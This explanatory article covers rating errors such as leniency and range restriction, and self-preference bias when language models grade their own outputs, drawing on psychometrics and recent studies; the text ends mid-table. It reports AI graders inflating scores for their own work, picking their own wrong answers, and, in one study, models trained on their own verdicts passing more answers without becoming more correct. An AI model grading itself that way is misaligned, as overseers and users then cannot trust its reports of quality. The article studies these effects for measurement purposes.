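# Leniency and range restriction when language models grade their own outputs

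## Self-grading and the names of rating errors

Self-grading means asking a language model to score something it produced, such as an answer, a piece of code, or a plan. The score is usually a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, and it usually informs a decision. A program may discard every answer below a certain score, keep only the highest-scoring one, or use the scores as rewards for further training. The scores can be too high across the board, an error that psychologists call leniency. They can also show range restriction, which means they fall within a narrow part of the scale, so good and bad work get nearly the same score.

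The terms "leniency" and "range restriction" are much older than language models. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work, have catalogued human raters' errors since about 1920, and their definitions fit any grader, whether a person or a model. They also warned against judging the accuracy of ratings by the statistics researchers normally use to detect rating errors, which are almost worthless for that purpose. Anyone who judges a model's self-grades by how high or how bunched they look can make the same mistake.

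### Where models grade their own work

Code review is the most familiar case. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one proposed change to Claude Code, a product whose code the model Claude mostly writes, went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

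Reviews often end with a numeric score. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for Claude, uses five model reviewers to check each proposed change. It then grades the model's own findings by giving each reported problem a confidence score from 0 to 100, and by default posts only those that score 80 or more.

Models also use self-grades to decide when to stop revising. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write a mathematical proof and then score it. A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, sound logic with minor errors or omissions earns 0.5, and a fatal flaw earns 0. The model keeps revising until it gives its proof a 1 or runs out of attempts. When the researchers ran 32 of these revision runs in parallel on one problem, they used the model's own scores to pick the best proof.

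This way of picking a winner is also common outside mathematics. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to beat a baseline procedure in which a model writes 8 or 16 solutions to a problem, scores each from 1 to 10 without seeing the others, and submits the highest-scoring one. They found that scores given in isolation are often too high for plausible but wrong solutions.

The last use is as a training signal. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan and colleagues, introduced a scheme in which the model being trained scores its own responses, and the scores serve as its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a simpler version, in which a frozen copy of the starting model reads each new answer and replies yes or no, and nobody supplies the correct answers. A yes earns a reward of 1 and a no earns 0.

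There is evidence that models grade their own work leniently. An engineer at Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that coding agents "reliably skew positive when grading their own work", and Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate the same output more favorably when the prompt presents it as their own. Describing the kind and size of this error requires the terms psychologists use for rating errors.

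### Leniency, range restriction, central tendency and halo

*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than twenty rating studies from 1975 to 1977 and found that researchers used each of these terms for different ideas and measured it with different statistics. The definitions below mostly follow the paper's revised ones.

*Leniency* is scoring higher than the work warrants, and *severity* is scoring lower. Judging what the work warrants requires a trusted standard, which most workplaces lack. Researchers therefore compared the mean score with the midpoint of the scale (5.5 on a 1–10 scale, not 5) and treated a mean above the midpoint as leniency. Saal and colleagues found this to be by far the most popular method, but they criticized its assumption that average performance should fall at the midpoint. Employers hire and train people to perform better than that.

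Researchers also used two other statistics to look for leniency. One was skewness, which measures how lopsided the scores are. They interpreted negative skew, where most scores are high and a thin tail extends toward the low end, as leniency. The other was a test of whether the average scores from several raters of the same people differ by more than chance. This test can detect that some raters are more lenient than others, but not that all of them are too lenient.

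*Range restriction* is the clustering of scores around any point of the scale, whether high, low or middle. The usual measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A small standard deviation means the scores are close together. Some researchers instead used kurtosis, a measure of how peaked the distribution is. With several raters, researchers can also test whether the people rated receive reliably different average scores. If they do not, the ratings do not distinguish between them.

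*Central tendency* is the special case of range restriction in which scores cluster around the midpoint, as happens when a rater is reluctant to call anything very good or very bad. Saal and colleagues warned against treating the two terms as synonyms. A grader who gives everything an 8 or a 9 also restricts the range, but far from the midpoint. Identifying the error therefore requires both the standard deviation, which shows whether scores are bunched, and the mean, which shows where.

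*Halo* arises when a grader scores several separate qualities but lets one overall impression decide every score. The Anthropic engineer's work on web design is a good place to look for it, because a separate model graded each page on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The engineer had noticed that Claude's pages were usually sound on craft and functionality but bland in design and originality. A grader with a strong halo would miss that pattern and give a page an 8 for originality because it works well. The common statistic for halo is the average correlation between the scores on different qualities. A second statistic measures how much one rater's scores for a single piece of work vary from quality to quality, with little variation counting as halo.

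These statistics can disagree about which rating format is more prone to error. Saal and colleagues describe a study of their own in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on an ordinary graphic scale and on a "mixed standard" scale, where the rater marks each person as better than, equal to or worse than a series of described behaviors. The mixed standard format appeared less lenient when the mean rating was compared with the scale's midpoint, but the graphic format appeared less lenient when judged by skewness. Similarly, the graphic format showed less halo when measured by the correlations between qualities, but the mixed standard format showed less when measured by the spread of ratings across qualities.

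### Four drafts and three graders

For example, suppose a model writes four drafts that score 3, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale of 1 to 10 by a trusted outside standard. Three graders then score the same drafts.

| | Trusted score | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Draft 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Draft 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Draft 4 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
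| Mean minus midpoint | 0 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Grader A is lenient but shows no other error. It gives every draft two points too many, which preserves the order and the spread. Grader B is lenient and also restricts the range. Grader C has the correct mean, but its scores are restricted around the midpoint, so it shows central tendency. It also shows scale compression, because the weakest draft gets too much (5 instead of 3) and the strongest too little (6 instead of 8). Skewness is zero in all four columns because each set of scores is symmetric about its own mean, so a researcher who relied on skew alone would wrongly conclude that A and B are not lenient.

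Suppose a score of 7 means "good enough to ship". By the trusted scores, only draft 4 should ship. Grader A passes drafts 2, 3 and 4, B passes all four, and C passes none. Someone who knows the size of A's error can correct for it by raising the pass mark from 7 to 9, so that only draft 4 passes. No pass mark can separate draft 4 from draft 3 for B or C, because each grader gives those two drafts the same score. But if the pass mark had been 6 from the start, C would have made no mistakes, passing drafts 3 and 4 and failing the other two. How much range restriction harms pass/fail decisions therefore depends on where the pass mark falls relative to the cluster of scores.

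If the task is to submit the best of the four drafts, A's two extra points are harmless because A still picks draft 4 every time. B and C give drafts 3 and 4 the same score, so they have to choose between them at random. AUROC measures how well a grader ranks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good output scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half. A grader that guesses gets 0.5, and one that scores every good output above every bad one gets 1.0. If draft 4 is the only good one, A has an AUROC of 1.0. B and C each score it above two of the three bad drafts and tie it with the third, which gives 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. B and C are equally good at ranking, even though their mean scores differ by three points.

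Self-grades used as training rewards behave more like a ranking, at least under some methods. Shao and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same problem, so a constant two-point bonus cancels out. But if every answer in the group gets the same score, none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from. By contrast, a rule to revise until the score is perfect works like a pass mark at the top of the scale. Under A's scoring, draft 4 already gets a 10, so revision stops even though its true quality is 8.

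On a scale with a maximum score, leniency can also cause range restriction. If grader A scored a fifth draft with a trusted score of 9, its two extra points would make 11, but the scale ends at 10, so the draft would tie with draft 4. The better the work, the more A's leniency turns into range restriction at the top of the scale. On a yes-or-no scale this happens immediately, because a grader can be lenient only by marking more items yes.

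### How people rate themselves

Psychologists have a good deal of data on how people grade themselves. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, pooled 128 independent samples that compared employees' ratings of their own job performance with their supervisors' ratings. They looked at agreement about order and level separately, much as the example above does.

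Agreement between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings on rank order was weak, with a correlation of .22 across 115 samples and 37,752 people. Self-ratings therefore account for about 5% of the variation in supervisors' ratings (.22 squared is about .05). Correcting for the unreliability of the ratings raises the correlation to .34, which is still modest.

On level, people in Western samples rated themselves higher than their supervisors did, by d = 0.32 (89 samples, 35,417 people). The statistic d exists because firms use different scales, and a gap of half a point means one thing on a five-point scale and another on a hundred-point scale. It divides the gap by the spread:

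d = (mean self-rating − mean supervisor rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

A d of 0.32 means that the average self-rating is about a third of a standard deviation above the average supervisor rating. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the typical self-rating is higher than about 63% of the supervisors' ratings. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap is about half a point. Grader A in the example is far more lenient, since a gap of two points divided by a standard deviation of 1.8 gives a d of 1.1. People do rate their own job performance leniently, but the effect is not enormous, and the poor agreement on who performs well should usually concern an employer more.

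The 0.32 is the gap between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, and neither is a true measure of performance. Adler, Campion and colleagues (2016), in *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings*, a debate among psychologists and practitioners, note that two sets of raters in an organization typically correlate only in the .50s when they judge the same people. The debaters who favor abolishing ratings add that supervisors have their own reasons to give high ratings, which bring their subordinates rewards, keep relations pleasant and make the supervisors look competent. If supervisors are lenient too, self-ratings exceed true performance by more than 0.32.

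People do not always overrate themselves. Heidemeier and Moser found that the size of the gap between self-ratings and others' ratings depended on context and on the format and content of the scale. Atwater, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Are cultural characteristics associated with the relationship between self and others' ratings*, studied leadership ratings and found leniency in individualistic cultures, in peer and subordinate ratings as well as self-ratings. For personality, the gap nearly disappears. The meta-analysis *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compared people's descriptions of their own traits with other people's descriptions of them across 152 samples and 33,033 people, and found an average difference of −0.038 standard deviations. A general claim that people overrate themselves therefore oversimplifies the human evidence, and assuming the same of models would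 be too crude a starting point.

### Why high, bunched scores may be true

Leniency and range restriction have so far looked like defects, which suggests that ratings with less of them are better. Testing this requires knowing how good the rated work was.

For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) had videotapes made of people performing two jobs. Fourteen expert judges studied the tapes and rated each performer on several dimensions. They agreed almost perfectly, with a median intraclass correlation of .97 (1 would be complete agreement), and Borman treated the average of their ratings as the true score. Then 146 college students watched the tapes and rated the performers, so Borman could compute each student's error statistics and, separately, the student's accuracy.

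One objection is that experts may share the same prejudices, and averaging their ratings would then only make the prejudice look reliable. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, answers this by describing how Borman and his co-workers built true scores. Experts first specified the level of performance that each tape should show, writers scripted it, and experts then rated the finished tape. Their ratings had to match the specification. The scores could still be wrong, but they rest on more than agreement among the experts.

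Borman's students had stable rating habits within a job. Their halo and range restriction also carried over reasonably well between the two jobs, but students who were lenient about one job were not reliably lenient about the other. This suggests that measuring a grader's leniency once and subtracting it from all later ratings may not work, though the result concerns people, not models.

"Accuracy" in these studies has a precise meaning, which goes back to the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Cronbach showed in 1955 that the total distance between a rater's scores and the true scores splits into four parts. *Elevation* concerns the overall mean. *Differential elevation* concerns how the rater places the people rated relative to one another, averaged over all qualities. *Stereotype accuracy* concerns which qualities run high or low across the whole group, and *differential accuracy* concerns telling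 people apart within each quality. When there is only one quality to score, as with the four drafts, the last two drop out and the arithmetic is simple:

average squared error = (difference between the means)² + average squared error left once each set of scores has its own mean subtracted

For grader A this gives 4 = 4 + 0, all elevation. For C it gives 2 = 0 + 2, all differential elevation. B has both kinds of error, so its total is 11 = 9 + 2. C has the lowest total squared error of the three graders, even though its grades don't help pick a winner.

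In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) pooled ten studies with a combined N of 1,096 and correlated the standard measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. If the error measures were valid, raters with more "error" should have been clearly less accurate, but the average correlation was .05, close to zero. Even at the 90th percentile of the distribution, after statistical corrections, the correlation was only .11. They also found no conditions under which the error measures worked. They recommended that researchers stop using rater errors as indirect signs of accuracy. Murphy and Adler's other co-authors on the abolitionist side later called such measures "virtually useless" for this purpose.

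The statistics that Murphy and Balzer examined are mostly calculated from the ratings alone, which can't show whether a grader is accurate. Grader A is both lenient and inaccurate, but we can tell that A is inaccurate only because the table includes trusted scores. Suppose the four drafts had actually been worth 8, 8, 9 and 9. Grader B's scores would then be perfect, but their mean would still be three points above the midpoint and their standard deviation would still be 0.5, so B would look just as lenient and restricted as before.

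Members of real groups often do perform well and at similar levels. Saal and colleagues give the example of weight lifters rated for strength, who ought to score high and close together. They add that the scale may also be at fault. If four of its five labels describe bad performance and one describes good, a sensible rater would not put an average worker at the numerical middle. Adler and colleagues imagine two managers, one who gives 4s and 5s and one who gives 2s and 3s. The first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better people, and there may be no way to find out which.

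Similar self-grades can reflect very different levels of accuracy, as two results for language models show. On the 2024 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, human experts judged that DeepSeekMath-V2, given a great deal of computing time, had solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and the last one with minor errors. An honest self-grader using the model's own scale would have to award eleven 1s and a 0.5. The mean would be 0.96 on a scale with a midpoint of 0.5, with hardly any spread and a strong negative skew, so the grades would show leniency or range restriction by every classical statistic. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models against their own verdicts on school-level mathematics problems, with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the model passed as correct rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share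 that was actually correct stayed at 0.20. The 0.96 would be accurate and the 0.94 is far too high, but the self-grades alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

Halo has the same weakness. Adler and colleagues ask whether an average correlation of .50 among a manager's ratings on four qualities is too high or too low. Nobody can answer that outside a laboratory, because people who plan well may also write well. Tallarigo calls the correlation among the true scores *true halo*, and defines *halo error* as the observed correlation minus the true one. In his experiment, raters whose scores showed more halo were in some respects more accurate, and raters with higher average scores came closer to the experts on overall level. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) reviewed the research and concluded that every major element of the traditional idea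 of halo error was wrong or problematic. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) found that training reduced raters' halo but did not change their accuracy.

Leniency and range restriction are still real. When trusted scores exist, leniency is the grader's mean minus the trusted mean, and it is an inaccuracy by definition. Adler and colleagues thought such scores were prohibitively difficult to get in ordinary workplaces. They are often much easier to get for language models, since a program passes or fails its tests and a school mathematics problem has a known answer. They remain hard to get for a web page, an essay or a plan, where the outside standard is usually another opinion.

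## Telling leniency toward one's own work from better work

A model that scores its own answers above other models' answers may do so because its answers are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten language models grade their own and each other's work without telling them which model had produced it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave its own work an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the other models' work 3.79, the widest gap of the ten. But nearly every other grader also put Kimi's work near the top, so the gap is poor evidence of bias.

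Researchers call it *self-preference* when a model scores its own outputs above equally good outputs from other authors. It is hard to measure because researchers have to establish how good the outputs are without relying on the model being tested.

### The additive model

Most studies of self-preference rest on some version of one simple account of where a score comes from:

score = quality of the output + the grader's general severity + an extra term for own work + error

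Severity here is the number of points a grader adds to every score, so it is negative for a strict grader and positive for a lenient one. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, combines quality and severity in a similar way. The own-work term applies only when the grader is also the author. It is positive if the model favors its own work and negative if it marks that work down.

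Suppose a model gives its own essay an 8 and a rival's essay a 6. Severity can't explain the gap, since the same grader gave both scores, but the two points could reflect better writing, self-preference or a mixture. Now suppose a human reader gives the model's essay a 7. Comparing the 8 with the 7 takes quality out of the picture, since both scores are for the same essay, but the model may just be a softer grader than the human. The gap between employees' self-ratings and their supervisors' ratings has this defect, because supervisors may be stricter with everyone. Isolating the own-work term takes both comparisons:

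own-work term = (model's score for its own essay − model's score for the rival's) − (human's score for the model's essay − human's score for the rival's)

If the human gives the model's essay a 7 and the rival's a 5, the human's scores differ by the same two points as the model's, and the own-work term is 2 − 2 = 0. If the human gives both essays a 7, the term is 2 − 0 = 2.

This ignores error, which should average out over many essays, and assumes that the human has no favorite. It also assumes that a point represents the same difference in quality for both graders. A model that keeps all its scores within a small part of the scale violates that assumption, and the effects appear in Chae and colleagues' data.

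### Human scores as the control

The most direct application comes from Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*. Nine models answered 596 prompts, a mixture of open questions and texts to summarize, which produced 5,364 outputs. The same nine models then graded the outputs on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Three trained human raters also scored each output on each quality, and their average stood in for its true quality. The researchers then used regression, a method that finds the values which best fit the data, to estimate the parts of this equation:

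model's score = constant + grader's severity + slope × human score + own-work term + family term + adjustment for the quality scored + error

The slope allows a point to mean different things to different graders. A grader with a slope of 0.5 gives half a point more for every extra point from the humans, and the equation separates that from self-preference. The family term applies when a model grades the output of another model from the same family, such as one Claude model grading another.

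GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave their own outputs higher scores than the human ratings predicted. The older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower than predicted, mainly on faithfulness. The Claude and GPT models also favored outputs from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral models did not. This family bias may be weak in newer work. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that graders favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

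The effects in *Play Favorites* were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare them to a score difference of 0.02, when most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00. This is a fifth of that range, so it could change which model ranks first, but it would rarely push a bad answer over a pass mark.

Even this small effect may be partly an artifact, because the human scores used to control for quality were noisy. The raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. (All three gave the same rating 81% of the time, but chance agreement is high when most ratings are high.) Noisy scores control for only part of the difference in quality. If GPT-4o's answers are better than the human scores indicate, and its ratings reflect this, the regression will count some of that difference as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the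 problem and, as a check, replaced the human scores with the average scores of models from other families. The estimates stayed similar.

Neither version would remove the effect of an idiosyncratic grading preference. If a model gives higher grades to answers with numbered lists and also writes such lists itself, its own answers will get a bonus, even though it would give the same bonus to anyone else's lists.

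### Answers that are right or wrong

Math and programming offer a firmer standard than human opinion. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 math problems, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In these pairwise comparisons, the grader picked the better of two answers or declared a tie, and gave no numeric score. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, because models often favor an answer based on its position.

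Models that solved more problems also picked their own solutions more often, and the solutions they picked were usually right. In math comparisons where only one of the two solutions was right, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the times it picked its own. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still picked it 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because a strong model's solution is rarely the wrong one. For example, a model might have the right solution in 96 of 100 pairs that each contain one right and one wrong solution. If it picks its own solution in all 96 cases and in 86% of the other four, it chooses itself about 99 times, and 96 of those choices, or 97%, are correct. The 97% is weak evidence about bias, since a grader that always chose its own solution without reading either would be correct 96 times out of 100.

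The 86% is more worrying, and Chen and colleagues call it harmful self-preference. Harmful self-preference tended to be higher in stronger models on the math and factual questions. But a wrong answer is also a sign that the model has misunderstood the problem. If the model calculates 12, it will probably favor any solution that ends in 12, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the author. For each question that a model got wrong, they found another model's wrong answer to the same question. The first model then compared that answer with the same correct answer it had faced before. On open-ended tasks, where nothing is strictly right or wrong, they mostly relied on other models to say which answer was worse. Self-preference is then whatever the swap removes:

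excess = probability of picking one's own wrong answer − probability of picking another model's wrong answer

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older method measured exceeded this baseline. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, which was 7.6 points lower than the chance it gave other models' wrong answers.

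The 10.4% is easy to misread, however, because a grader that guessed at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time. The older method counts those picks as self-preference, and the new one excludes them. Much of the drop therefore reflects the ordinary rate at which a confused grader picks a bad answer. The remaining excess could still be large for particular models. Qwen2.5-72B started at 54.1% on the math problems and still had an excess of 20 percentage points, although that estimate used only 20 questions. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23 points on the factual test, based on 58 questions.

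Two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways, and a grader may find its own mistake the most plausible. To account for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only rival answers that matched the grader's own wrong answer. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so the remaining excess is harder to explain as the grader merely agreeing with its own conclusion.

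### Pairs of equal quality

Most requests to a language model have no answer key, and human raters are expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead used two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge which answers were equally good. Twenty other models answered 100 everyday requests, and these two scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same request counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

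Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one. The researchers counted a vote for the model's own answer only if the model picked it in both orders of presentation. For a baseline, they took pairs of equal answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair, and recorded how often the grader picked that one in both orders.

self-preference = rate of picking one's own answer − baseline rate

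Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for itself, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against itself, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were too close to zero to classify. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably more or less biased.

The pairs were probably less equal than the method requires. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by a median of 0.38 points, more than the 0.25-point cutoff for calling two answers equal. Averaging their scores helps somewhat. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs.

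The baseline also does less than Yang and colleagues intended. They wanted it to subtract a grader's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but their definition counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer designated once. A grader that always picks the longer answer, or always the shorter one, will therefore pick the designated answer exactly half the time. The baseline drops below 0.5 only when the grader's choice changes with the order of the answers. It corrects for sensitivity to order, but if LongCat favors long answers and writes them, that preference is still part of the 0.307.

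A score near zero can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B looks fair at −0.001, but it picked its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Its choices depended mostly on the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues detected this by testing whether each model could pick the better of two answers at least 2.5 points apart. Seven of the twenty models, including this one, got fewer than 80% right. Of the remaining thirteen, six favored themselves by more than 0.08 and four favored others by more than 0.08.

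They also tried to reduce the bias in four models that favored themselves. The grader had to pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving an overall verdict, and the majority decided. This was meant to limit halo, where a familiar layout could lift an answer on every quality at once. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, but LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less.

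### Work with no writing style to recognize

In all of these experiments the graders read text, and a model may respond to its own phrasing. Chae and colleagues instead had ten models choose constraints for a story without writing it. The models chose from 200 one-sentence constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, for a total of 300 selections across all ten models.

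The ten models then graded every selection three times, for a total of 9,000 gradings, scoring it from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give each other meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point). The wording couldn't reveal who had made a selection, because everyone chose from the same sentences. The choice of sentences still could in principle, since a simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

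| Grader | Own selections | Others' selections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.86 | 4.34 | +0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.73 | 4.49 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.41 | 4.21 | +0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.51 | 5.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.94 | 6.02 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
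| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

Seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher, but the difference was statistically significant only for Kimi, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Grok and the smaller Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower.

Chae and colleagues then fitted the additive model, with a severity for each grader, a quality for each author and each selection, and one own-work term for all ten models. They estimated the own-work term at +0.181, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.23. Apart from rounding, this equals the average of the ten gaps in the table. When every grader scores every author's work equally often, each grader's severity and each author's quality count equally on both sides of the comparison, so controlling for them can't change the average.

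The effect disappeared only when the researchers dropped two graders, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two had put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every quality, so their ratings barely distinguished the selections. Without them, the own-work term was +0.003, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.06. This is puzzling at first because neither grader had much of a gap to remove, and the average gap of the other eight is larger, at +0.23.

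In an invented example, models P, Q and R each write one essay. P and Q grade accurately and without favoritism, while R gives every essay a 5.

| Grader | P's essay | Q's essay | R's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of the three favors itself. But the self-grades (6, 6 and 5) average 5.67 and the other six scores average 4.67, so the additive model gives an own-work term of +1. Differences in severity can't explain this, since each grader's average is 5. The model predicts a low score for a weak essay from every grader, but R gives its own weak essay a 5, and part of the excess is counted in the own-work term. Without R's grades, the term falls to 0, because P and Q agree about every essay. If R had written the best essay instead of the worst, its flat scores would have made the term negative.

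Chae and colleagues' averages imply that something similar happened in their experiment. The eight remaining graders gave their own selections 4.51 on average and everyone else's 4.28. For the own-work term among those eight to be near zero, they must have given one another's selections about 4.5 and those of the two dropped models, Llama and Mistral, about 3.5. Llama and Mistral gave their own selections 5.51 and 5.94.

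The two dropped graders don't seem to have favored themselves, since they scored everyone else's selections about as high. But their self-grades were still roughly two points above what the other eight graders gave the same work. A self-grade can be far too lenient without any self-preference, because the grader is lenient with weak work in general.

Dropping graders after looking at their scores is open to objection, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the own-work term vary from model to model. The average stayed at +0.181, but its interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, and the standard deviation between models was 0.41. This result supports their conclusion less strongly than the +0.003 did, because it allows for a modest average self-preference. It also suggests that models differ too much for one number to describe them. No human graded the selections, so quality in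 this experiment means only what the ten models agree on.

### How much self-preference is left

Self-preference does the most harm when someone else's work is better, and the newest models still fall short of skilled people at some jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model choosing between its own draft and an employee's might keep the worse one. That alone wouldn't establish an own-work term above zero, because a model that can't tell why the human's work is better might also prefer another model's output to it. Roytburg and colleagues' swap would help distinguish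 these explanations by having the model compare the same human work with another model's output of similar quality.

Most self-grading uses numeric scales, where the self-preference that remains after the controls is small on average. It was about 0.02 in *Play Favorites*, and between zero and a fifth of a point out of 7 in Chae and colleagues' blind grading. Their second experiment, which told graders that a selection was their own, did raise scores. Pairwise comparisons have produced bigger effects, such as the 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B. One likely reason is that a slight preference can decide a close comparison but would move a numeric score by only a fraction of a point.

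The studies disagree about which models are biased, and sometimes about the direction of the bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored its own answers in *Play Favorites*, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' test. Those are different models, so both results may be right. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are harder to reconcile. On requests from the AlpacaEval collection, Roytburg and colleagues found that it slightly favored its own answers, while Yang and colleagues found a slight bias against them. Roytburg's team looked only at answers that were worse than the alternative, and Yang's team only at answers of equal quality. A model might favor its own answers when they are worse and underrate them when they are equally good, but nobody has tested that.

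The studies also differ on whether stronger models show more self-preference. Chen and colleagues found more harmful self-preference in stronger models, and Roytburg and colleagues still saw the trend in larger models after subtracting their baseline, but Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the bias and the quality of a model's answers. Having the grader reason step by step before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and in Yang and colleagues' test, reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

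Graders differ in general severity by much more than any of these average effects on numeric scores. In Chae and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave them 6.02. That 2.5-point gap is about fourteen times the +0.181 effect of grading one's own work across the full set of graders. For someone setting a pass mark, the choice of grader matters far more than whether the grader is also the author.

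## How strict model graders are, whoever wrote the text

A model can favor its own work and still grade it too harshly. If it takes ten points off every essay but adds three back to its own, its self-grades will be seven points too low. Researchers usually measure a grader's general severity on text by students or other models, so most of the evidence is not about self-grading.

### The many-facet Rasch model

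The additive model treats severity as a fixed number of points, which breaks down near the ends of a scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre set out in 1989, gets around this by predicting the probability of each score instead of the score itself. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

log(probability of the next higher score / probability of the current score) = quality − grader severity − dimension difficulty − threshold

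The left side is a log-odds, measured in logits. At zero logits the two neighboring scores are equally likely, and at one logit the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower. Each text has a quality and each grader has a severity. A higher severity means a stricter grader, whereas in the additive model a strict grader had a negative value. Dimension difficulty accounts for high scores being harder to get on some dimensions than on others. Each step on the scale has its own threshold, since going from 3 to 4 may be harder than going from 2 to 3.

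For example, two graders might score an essay with a quality of 1 on a scale of 1 to 4. The scale's three steps have thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, and the dimension difficulty is 0. The graders differ only in severity, which is 0 for the lenient one and 1 for the strict one. For the step from 2 to 3, the lenient grader's log-odds are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, so a 3 is 2.7 times as likely as a 2. The strict grader's log-odds are 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0, so a 3 and a 2 are equally likely. Repeating this for all three steps gives the probability of each score, which can be used to calculate the average score each grader would give over many readings.

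| Quality of the essay | Lenient grader's average | Strict grader's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 3.22 | 0.45 |

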